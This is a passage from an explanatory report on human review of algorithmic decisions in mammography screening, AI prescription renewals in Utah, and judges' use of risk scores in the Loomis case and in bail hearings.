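The German study, PRAIM, shows more clearly how the readers used the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. For each scan, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used it.

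The software tagged 57 per cent of scans as "normal", and radiologists saw this tag in their worklist before they opened the scan. For the 1.5 per cent it rated most suspicious, the software showed an alert only if the radiologist had already judged the scan unsuspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8), and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures depend on a large statistical adjustment. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The adjustment held up in several checks, but it cannot replace random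 assignment.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. PRAIM also had no results yet on interval cancers, so it provides weaker evidence than MASAI on whether the extra detections helped the women.

The alert appeared on 2,233 scans in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment on 1,077 of these, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. The radiologist judges the scan before the alert appears, so the first reading remains independent of the AI.

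The "normal" tag works in the opposite order, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, readers found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the software had also classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, so this is only a hint that the tag made readers miss cancers. But we would expect this difference if automation bias affected them, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may exploit this bias to reduce needless recalls.

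### Passing on only the doubtful cases

If readers find so little in the scans tagged "normal", a programme might stop having anyone read those scans. Eisemann and colleagues modelled this and found that radiologists would have had 57 per cent fewer scans to read, while the AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent above the control group's. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that readers found in the tagged scans, but avoided 1,905 recalls. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole.

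This arrangement is a form of selective referral, in which the system decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. Suppose a program gives each scan a score from 0 to 1. It clears scans below 0.1, recalls women whose scans score above 0.9, and sends everything in between to a radiologist.

| Woman | Score | Has cancer? | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
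| A | 0.02 | No | Program | She correctly gets a normal result |
| B | 0.03 | Yes | Program | She wrongly gets a normal result, and nobody looks at the scan |
| C | 0.45 | Yes | Radiologist | The radiologist can find the cancer |
| D | 0.55 | No | Radiologist | The radiologist can clear her |
| E | 0.96 | No | Program | She has a needless recall, and further tests can clear her |
| F | 0.97 | Yes | Program | She correctly gets a recall |

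The program is confident about B and E but wrong about both. E's mistake comes to light because a recall leads to further tests. Selective referral uses the program's confidence to decide which cases a radiologist reads, so B's mistake goes unnoticed however good the radiologist is. This approach works well if most of the program's errors are among its doubtful cases, but it fails when the program is confident about a difficult case.

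*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study that applied MASAI's software to past scans, suggests how often this could happen. The newest version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for an older version. Both versions gave that score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers, so the update helped only with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some interval cancers were probably not visible on the earlier scan, and a score of 9 is not a confident "normal", so the study does not show that the software would have cleared all the rest. But under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader.

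The thresholds may also need to change from place to place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. Without that trial run, a hospital could have sent the wrong scans to its radiologists without immediately noticing.

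A random sample of the cleared scans would have to be very large to reveal missed cancers. At the rate in PRAIM's AI group, readers would find one cancer in about 7,700 scans tagged "normal", so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. Tracking interval cancers requires less reading time, but the results can take up to two years.

### Humans only on appeal

*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an algorithm make the initial decision and a human expert review it only if an affected person appeals. Its medical examples include organ allocation, fertility care and hospital readmission. A patient whom an algorithm ranked too low for a kidney, for instance, could ask a panel to consider circumstances that the data left out.

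Selective review is modelled on the court system, in which a trial court decides every case and an appeal court hears only those that a party brings to it. Cohen and colleagues argue that this divides labour efficiently, because the algorithm handles the volume while the reviewers have time for moral or clinical reasoning and for facts that are hard to quantify. That seems right for contested cases, since a panel that hears ten appeals a week can study each one more closely than a radiologist can study each of hundreds of scans.

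But a patient can appeal only after noticing that something may be wrong. The losing side in court knows that it has lost, usually has a lawyer and often has the judge's reasons. Woman B in the table gets a letter with good news, so she has no reason to appeal until she finds a lump, and by then it is too late for an early diagnosis.

Appeals therefore suit decisions that refuse something a person has asked for, such as a treatment or a place on a waiting list. Even then, patients need to know that an algorithm was involved and what it took into account. Patients with more education or a persistent doctor will probably appeal more often. A low number of appeals could mean either that the algorithm is accurate or that patients don't know how to object, so a hospital that relies on appeals would still have to look for errors in the cases of patients who never appeal.

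### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI prescription renewals that may eventually involve no clinician. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there through a chatbot. The state has a "regulatory sandbox", which lets it suspend some rules so that a company can try a new technology. A resident pays $4, picks a drug from a list of about 190 and answers questions about their health. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and can then send a pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start new treatments, change doses or renew controlled drugs.

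The pilot is meant to remove doctors in stages. In the first phase, Doctronic's doctors review every request before a prescription goes out. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a second phase in which doctors review the next 1,000 prescriptions in each group of drugs after they are issued, and a third in which the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes checks on 10 per cent of cases in the second phase and random sampling in the third. In both accounts, the pilot would move from a human in the loop to selective referral with some auditing.

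The pilot has moved slowly. To leave the first phase, the system must renew at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes, Deseret News (2026) reported, for a total of at least 2,250. Between January and September it received 2,317 requests and completed fewer than 600, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. On those figures, it could hardly have qualified for the next phase by the end of September. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in August, so the pilot has produced little evidence so far about AI prescribing without a doctor's review.

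In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The company prefers a figure of 97 per cent, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. But a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had wanted more information, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. The AI sent the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought nearly a third of these referrals were overly cautious. The company says it can tune the system to approve more.

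These reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Utah has since begun an independent review by ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. The company says no patient has been harmed.

In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues object that some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests, and that nothing public shows that the system has access to the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. As with woman B, if a patient's latest blood test shows that the dose is now wrong and the patient doesn't know it, the system may renew the drug with high confidence. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make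 access to health records a condition of the pilot, and compared the benefits with the information that clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since doctors also renew drugs without seeing the patient, but a patient's own doctor can at least look up the last test.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. Its chair, Alan Smith, said in Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that patients' conditions have often changed after six months. He added that the list of drugs includes blood thinners, which are dangerous for someone who has developed a stomach ulcer. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to halt the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused but later set up a joint working group with the board.

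*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has also approved pilots by Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI, and that two large health systems have signed on to the programme. The newer projects include first prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026). A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has already judged that the drug suits the patient.

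### A licence for the company or for the task

Utah's pilot is a temporary exception, but some campaigners want a permanent legal category. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill that would let states license companies to provide care through AI. The licence could cover "fully autonomous" systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without a person involved in each case. Versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 did not pass. The institute posted a revised text in September, and supporters will probably introduce similar bills in 2027.

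Under the terms described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a new company would get a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once its system performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Other licensing boards could not restrict reliance on the service. The company would have to carry malpractice insurance and name a doctor as medical director, but that doctor would not be automatically liable for what the AI did.

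The bill recognises a provider–patient relationship, which gives an injured patient a firmer basis for a claim than a website's terms of service. Its weakness is that, under the 90-day rule, a company could start treating patients before anyone outside it had examined the evidence if the regulator was busy. Nurses and doctors quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents health workers, say the bill would weaken patient protections. Cicero's health policy director attributes such opposition mainly to fears about jobs and income. Both claims could be true, but neither shows whether the systems are safe.

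The American Medical Association does not reject autonomous AI outright. In its October 2026 framework, it says that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". It accepts the word "licensure" only for permission to perform a defined clinical task, not to practise medicine. A second document, published later that month, would assign liability according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be liable for the AI's design, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for judgements they can meaningfully exercise. This approach is consistent with the association's call in November for a liability shield for doctors. It is also sound for any human in the loop, because it ties blame to what the person could have known and changed.

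### Access and accountability

The best argument for removing the clinician is that many patients do not have one. Price gave Michigan Law the example of an AI that does an eye specialist's work. If the rules require an eye specialist to check its answers, the AI is useless in a town without one.

Doctronic makes a similar case in its proposal to the state, which is attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and people who run out of refills may stop taking drugs they need. The argument is somewhat weaker for renewals than for Price's example, because a patient seeking a renewal has already found someone to write the original prescription. In the spring, the office acknowledged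 on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A quick renewal can also replace a useful appointment, and Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that patients may lose an opportunity for preventive care.

The main counterargument concerns accountability. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that when a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can identify a person with a licence, a supervising board and an insurer. With automated renewal, responsibility could fall on the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and Utah's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But the company's terms deny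 that a doctor–patient relationship exists, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The agreement also excuses the system from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, who might need it to prove a claim.

In the agreement, Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided that the doctor does nothing else and has no contact with the patient. That doctor is not a liability sponge, at least as far as the division is concerned. But patients then can't take the name on a prescription as assurance that anyone checked it.

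The access argument is a good reason not to require a specialist on every case, but someone still needs to understand the system's limits and answer for them. A rural patient may have to accept that no doctor will review a particular renewal. The state can still require the company to name a person who knows which test results the system cannot access, has the power to take a drug off the list, and is responsible if it stays on.

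## Requiring judges to justify their decisions

A statement of reasons is a judge's recorded explanation for a decision or sentence. Courts used such statements long before risk scores existed, and some now also rely on them to keep judges from deciding a case on a score alone.

Having to explain a decision may make the judge think harder about it. *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2017) mentions what lawyers call the "it won't write" phenomenon, in which a conclusion that seemed sound to the judge looks unbalanced on paper. Defendants also learn from the reasons what they can dispute. A defendant who hears that the judge counted two missed court dates against him can reply that he was in hospital on one of them. Written or spoken reasons also let a higher court check the decision. In Wisconsin, an appeal court can overturn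 a sentence that a judge imposed without explaining why.

A statement of reasons can improve a judge's thinking only if the judge works out the reasons before deciding. An appeal court can use reasons the judge worked out after the decision, as long as it can compare them with the evidence.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). In 2013 the state charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting, saying he had driven the car. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The state dropped the other three but had them "read in", which let the judge consider them at sentencing.

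The judge then received a background report that included Loomis's results from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores from 1 to 10, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Each score is based on how people with similar histories have behaved. Loomis was in the high-risk range on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be.

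The prosecutor nonetheless urged the judge to use the COMPAS risk scores. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The two charges carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *State v. Loomis*.

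Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. An expert witness for the defence testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request, saying that the scores had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without them.

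Loomis argued before the state's Supreme Court that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, in three ways.

His first claim was that he could not check whether the information used to sentence him was accurate, because Northpointe keeps its method secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. Checking the answers protects a defendant against a wrong entry, but it doesn't help one who thinks the program gives arrests too much weight, because Northpointe does not disclose the weights.

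He also claimed a right to an individual sentence rather than one based on how a group behaves. The court agreed that letting the score determine the sentence might be a problem, but held that a judge who weighs it with other facts about the defendant still passes an individual sentence. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10 per cent of cases.

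Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that this makes the predictions more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

### What the court required

The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the "determinative" factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

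Every background report that contains a COMPAS assessment must now set out these limits, along with five warnings:

- Northpointe has treated its method as a trade secret, so the court cannot see how COMPAS weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
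- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply together. A judge may use the score as one factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but not to decide whether the offender goes to prison. For someone like Loomis, who might have received probation, these are nearly the same decision.

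Two justices who agreed with the result wanted to go further. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would be hard for a trial judge. Abrahamson wrote that the Supreme Court had struggled to understand COMPAS and that neither side's lawyers could answer many of its questions. She added that the court had then refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief explaining the program.

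### Two explanations of the same sentence

Suppose a judge sentences a man to three years in prison for burglary, and a program has given him a risk score of 8 out of 10. The judge might explain the sentence like this:

> The assessment rates the defendant 8 out of 10 for risk of reoffending. He cannot be supervised safely in the community. I sentence him to three years in prison.

Or the judge might give this explanation:

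> The defendant broke into a house at night while a family was asleep upstairs. He was on probation for an earlier burglary and had stopped reporting to his probation officer. His lawyer proposes a drug treatment programme, but the defendant has left the same programme twice. I sentence him to three years in prison. The risk assessment supports this sentence, but I would have passed it without the assessment.

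A simple test is to cross out everything about the score and see whether the remaining reasons support the sentence. The first explanation then contains only a conclusion, so it fails under *Loomis*. The second still gives a reason the defendant can dispute. He might show that he left the programme once because it closed, and an appeal court could check that.

Nobody can check the judge's last sentence in the same way. Suppose the judge had been thinking of two years before seeing the 8, and then settled on three. The explanation would read just as well, because the burglary, the broken probation and the failed treatment could justify either term. Crossing out the score shows whether three years would be reasonable without it, but can't show whether this judge would have chosen that term.

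In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether the sentence could be justified without the COMPAS score and whether the judge would have imposed it anyway. The seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history could support the sentence, and his own lawyer said he would not have challenged it if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court concluded that the judge had "essentially" given the score little or no weight, although the judge had named it at sentencing as one of the reasons for refusing probation.

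That assurance may have been sincere, and even correct. But the judge gave it after the defence had challenged the sentence, when admitting that the score mattered could have meant a new hearing. Judges may also be wrong about what influenced them. The *Harvard Law Review* comment points to anchoring, in which a person's estimate moves towards a number they have already seen, often without their noticing. This uncertainty works against defendants, because in Wisconsin they must prove a claim that a judge relied on an improper factor by clear and convincing evidence.

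The other factors may not be independent of the score either. COMPAS's risk scores depend largely on criminal history, and Loomis's report recorded at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge cited his record under supervision, then said that the high scores reinforced that assessment. To the extent that the scores reflected the same record, the judge counted it twice, like the radiologist who treats an AI's response to a faint shadow as fresh evidence. An explanation that satisfies *Loomis* can therefore list several factors that come from the same few facts.

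A court could learn more about the score's influence by having judges record a provisional sentence before they open the risk assessment. A judge who then changed the sentence would have to explain why. If the sentence stayed the same, the record would support the claim that the score made no difference, which would otherwise rest on the judge's memory.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

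In Wisconsin, judges must explain every sentence, whether or not they agree with the algorithm's score. Some bail laws require a special explanation only when the judge departs from the recommendation, so agreeing takes less work.

The section of the New Jersey Revised Statutes titled *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2014) requires a judge whose order on release goes against the risk assessment's recommendation to explain why in the document that authorises the release. Judges already have a general duty to give reasons for their rulings, but they must add this written explanation only when they depart from the recommendation.

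In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey enforced the rule soon after the state's new bail system began. C.W., aged 20, was charged with attempting to sexually assault a child. The state's program uses nine factors to score defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk that they will fail to appear in court and the risk that they will commit a new crime. C.W. scored 1 on the first and 2 on the second. Even so, the recommendation was against release, with home detention and electronic monitoring if the judge did release him. The one-page report did not explain how the low scores led to this recommendation.

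The program left out C.W.'s juvenile record, which included an earlier attempted sexual assault and three years in a juvenile detention centre. The trial judge mentioned that record briefly but released him under home detention. When the appeal court asked for the missing written explanation, the judge referred again to the low scores and said nothing about the recommendation. Partly for that reason, the appeal court told the judge to reconsider. It could not tell how much the judge had relied on the scores. They were uninformative because C.W. had spent several years in custody, with little chance to miss a court date or commit a crime as an adult.

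The appeal court needed an explanation from the judge, but the rule requires judges to justify departing from a recommendation that may itself be unexplained. Defence lawyers argued that the program automatically recommended detention for anyone charged with sexual assault, and the state's lawyers did not know whether this was true. The court said the judge must explain a departure from the recommendation "whatever its genesis".

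New Jersey's court rules also make it easier to agree with a recommendation to detain, because a judge may treat the recommendation as sufficient evidence to overcome the presumption that a defendant should go free before trial. The judge doesn't have to do so, and may ask the prosecutor for more evidence. But for a busy judge, citing the program's recommendation is less work than writing an explanation for disagreeing with it.

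A 2011 reform in Kentucky made leniency the easier choice for judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how the state began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90 per cent of cases. A judge who wanted money bail anyway had to give a reason, but judges usually made these decisions by phone in a few minutes, so saying "flight risk" to the court officer on the line was enough. The state made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so in those cases judges had no recommendation to override.

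The recommendations made judges noticeably more lenient. Albright argues that this happened because they protected judges from blame, not because of the small effort of giving a reason. Judges already had the risk levels before the reform, so they learned little new about the defendant from the recommendations. But if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever set it, while a judge who departed from it is more exposed to blame. In an example Albright mentions, a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal partly because the bail had not been consistent with the risk assessment.

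Requiring judges to explain themselves only when they depart from the program's advice adds to this pressure. The law can make the duty to give reasons more or less demanding, and does not always tie it to the program's advice. Kentucky's current statute, as published by FindLaw, requires judges to consider the risk assessment, but they must give reasons in a written order only when they refuse to release someone on bail credit. Defendants who cannot pay bail earn this credit at $100 for each day in jail.

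Courts have good reason to require explanations only when judges depart from the program's recommendation. Bail judges decide many cases quickly, and if they had to explain each one, they would soon fall back on stock phrases, as busy radiologists would. Explanations of departures can also show the program's designers what it leaves out, such as a juvenile record. And if the program predicts better than the judge, the effort of explaining an override may prevent mistakes.

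If judges must explain only their departures from the program's recommendation, a judge who always agrees never has to show that they looked at the case. A defendant whom the program wrongly rates as dangerous may also receive a less thorough explanation than one whom the judge releases. It would be better to require specific reasons whenever a judge detains someone, whatever the program recommended, and a short note for other departures. Judges would then do most of their writing in the cases where a mistake puts someone in jail.

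### Virginia's law on AI in criminal justice

Virginia came close to requiring reasons for both agreement and disagreement. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), as Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced it that January, would have required a "qualified human decision maker" to review and approve an AI tool's recommendation before using it in a decision on pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole. It would also have required the record to include the recommendation and the person's rationale for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. WVTF reported in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that Hayes said the aim was to prevent over-reliance on AI tools.

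In February, a Senate committee replaced the bill's text, dropping the written rationale and instead barring decisions made "solely on the basis" of an AI tool's recommendation or prediction. The governor then proposed further changes. The enacted law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), also omits the word "solely". It requires the judge or other responsible official to make the decision and bars any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The law took effect on 1 July 2025, as the Supreme Court of Virginia notes in its rules on generative AI.

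The final wording is easier to satisfy. A judge who reads out whatever sentence the program recommends is involved in the decision, but would probably have broken the Senate's rule and could not have given much of the rationale that Hayes's version required. One could argue that such a judge has not "made" the decision, as the law requires, but that would be hard to prove without a record of what the judge considered.

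The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) covers decisions from pretrial detention to prosecution, parole and rehabilitation. Its definition of an AI tool includes any algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, so a simple points-based risk score would qualify if a computer calculated it. The law also subjects the use of a recommendation to "any challenge or objection permitted by law". Defendants may therefore use whatever objections already exist, but the law does not create a right to learn how the tool works or what the judge made of its output.

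This law does not require a Virginia judge to explain a decision, though other rules may. A defendant who wants to show that a judge simply followed the program may therefore have little of the judge's reasoning to quote.

### Testing the *Loomis* warnings

The *Harvard Law Review* comment predicted that Wisconsin's written warnings would have little effect. The warnings mention questions about racial bias but not how serious the problem is, so a judge cannot tell how far to discount a score. Judges also lack the information to work this out themselves, and the legal system, which widely endorses the tools, puts pressure on them to use them. The comment proposed stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose methods are secret.

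Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience information from 50 past cases, along with machine predictions of whether the defendants would reoffend. The researchers already knew which defendants had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed the participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but did not change whether they granted bail or help them identify the defendants who reoffended.

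The researchers then tried stronger warnings, but using plainer language and telling people that the predictions were not very accurate both made essentially no difference. This suggests that vagueness is not the only reason the warnings fail. The warnings also did not change bail decisions when participants saw the machine's prediction before making any decision of their own.

The combination of feedback, an incentive to be right and strong graphical warnings did have a clear effect. Participants followed the machine less, but they did so in the cases where it was closer to the truth. A general warning encourages distrust without showing which predictions are wrong, so it can make decisions worse even when people take it seriously.

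The participants were laypeople deciding on bail, while *Loomis* concerns professional judges sentencing defendants. Judges might take a warning from their own Supreme Court more seriously. But a judge could not work out from legal experience or the required warnings which of two defendants COMPAS had scored wrongly.

### Testing whether reasons improve decisions

Evidence on the duty to give reasons comes from experiments that did not involve algorithms. They examined other improper influences, such as dislike of a defendant, so they are only indirect evidence of whether explaining a sentence would weaken the influence of a risk score.

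The most encouraging evidence comes from *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), which reports three experiments with serving Chinese judges. In the first, Liu exposed the judges to something that made them feel negatively towards a defendant. It affected those who had to write down their reasons before deciding significantly less than those who decided straight away. In the second, making judges deliberate for a set period had a similar effect, so the benefit of writing may come largely from slowing the judge down. In the third, judges delegated the writing, as some do to their clerks, and this reinforced their biases, which suggests that letting an AI draft their reasons could do the same.

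Zenker and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Sweden. They sent judges a fictional assault case in which a witness had recently served two years for weapons offences, and asked how far this damaged his credibility. Some judges first had to list reasons for and against letting the conviction count. Among professional judges, 7 of the 143 who did not list reasons thought the conviction clearly or strongly counted against the witness, compared with none of the 96 who listed them. Most in both groups (76 and 79 per cent) thought it irrelevant. The researchers estimated an 87 per cent probability that listing reasons had reduced the professionals' bias, which they call weak evidence at best. They saw no improvement among 372 lay judges.

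The exercise had little bias to remove, which may explain the small effect. The groups may also have differed, because returning the questionnaire was optional and fewer judges returned the version that required more writing. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

The two results are compatible. Liu deliberately provoked a dislike that could distort the decision, while the Swedish judges mostly ignored the conviction anyway. A risk score may be harder to correct for than either, because the judge is allowed to consider it and must decide how much weight to give it. Writing reasons might help a judge notice an irrational dislike, but it may be less likely to reveal that a score of 8 got too much weight, because the score looks like a good reason.

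Giving reasons could also make judges stick more closely to rules. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) designed four pre-registered experiments to test this in hard cases, where a formal legal rule conflicts with what seems fair. They also examined how ruling on a hard case affects a later ruling on an easy one, and the reverse. Similarly, a judge who has to justify a decision may find it safer to cite an official risk score than an impression of the defendant, even where the law leaves the choice to the judge. A duty to give reasons might then increase agreement with the program, unless the judge also has to name independent grounds, as in Wisconsin.

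Judges may not find it difficult to give legal grounds for a biased decision. In Liu and Li (2019), *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, serving Chinese judges were influenced by factors they were legally required to ignore, then justified the results in ordinary legal terms. They interpreted legal standards to suit the outcome, adjusted whether a law applied, found or denied that one event had caused another, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. A reader of their opinions would have seen legal reasoning with no mention of those factors.

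A judge swayed by a risk score could do the same, and more easily, since the background report already lists past offences and failures on supervision. *Loomis* specifies what the explanation must contain, but the judge can add those factors after choosing the sentence. The explanation still has some value to the defendant. If the judge wrongly says the defendant abandoned drug treatment, the defendant can prove the error on appeal, whatever part the score played.

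## How judges use and override risk scores

A judge's stated reasons can't show how much a risk score influenced the decision, so researchers compare large numbers of decisions. They look at how often judges override the program's recommendation and whether those overrides turn out better than the recommendation would have. Most of this work concerns American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether an arrested person will wait for trial at home or in jail.

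### From a score to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common American tool, uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags defendants with a raised risk of violence. A second set of rules converts these results into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, explain that these rules also reflect state law, local policy and the county's resources. Two counties could therefore give the same person the same scores but different recommendations.

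*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a simpler rule in a large mid-Atlantic city with its own program. The program adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and sorts the totals into six bands. It recommends detention for anyone in the top band for risk of new crime, about 16 per cent of cases, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins.

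Judges can also consider facts that the program leaves out. The city's report describes the charges and where the defendant lives, and a pretrial officer can add warnings. In one case the program recommended releasing a homeless defendant with regular check-ins. The officer advised a harsher decision because the defendant seemed to threaten others, showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges.

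In Dane County, Wisconsin, the official deciding on pretrial release has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes hears about the defendant's job and family. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing there for a man with three pending cases who had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the defence wanted him released on a promise to return. The official called it "a close call" and followed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which favoured release.

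### The outcomes nobody can observe

If a judge releases someone against the program's advice and that person commits a crime, the mistake is visible. But if the judge jails someone the program would have released, nobody learns whether jail was necessary. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can record. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company knew which borrowers had repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

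Suppose a program recommends detaining 100 defendants, and a judge releases 60 of them anyway. Twelve of the 60 later miss court or are arrested again, which researchers call misconduct. The table shows three possibilities for the other 40.

| | Number of people | Misconduct if the judge chose well | Misconduct if the judge chose no better than chance | Misconduct if the judge chose badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
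| Released against the recommendation | 60 | 12 (20%) | 12 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| Detained, had the judge released them | 40 | 20 (50%) | 8 (20%) | 4 (10%) |

The court's records contain only the first row, which is the same in every column, so they do not show whether the judge released the safest 60 people or jailed the safest 40.

Assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score rules out the possibility that the judge noticed something the program did not. In the mid-Atlantic city, the share of judges who appear to do worse than the program ranges from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have misbehaved or that none would. Any study of overrides therefore needs some way to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

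### The Dane County trial

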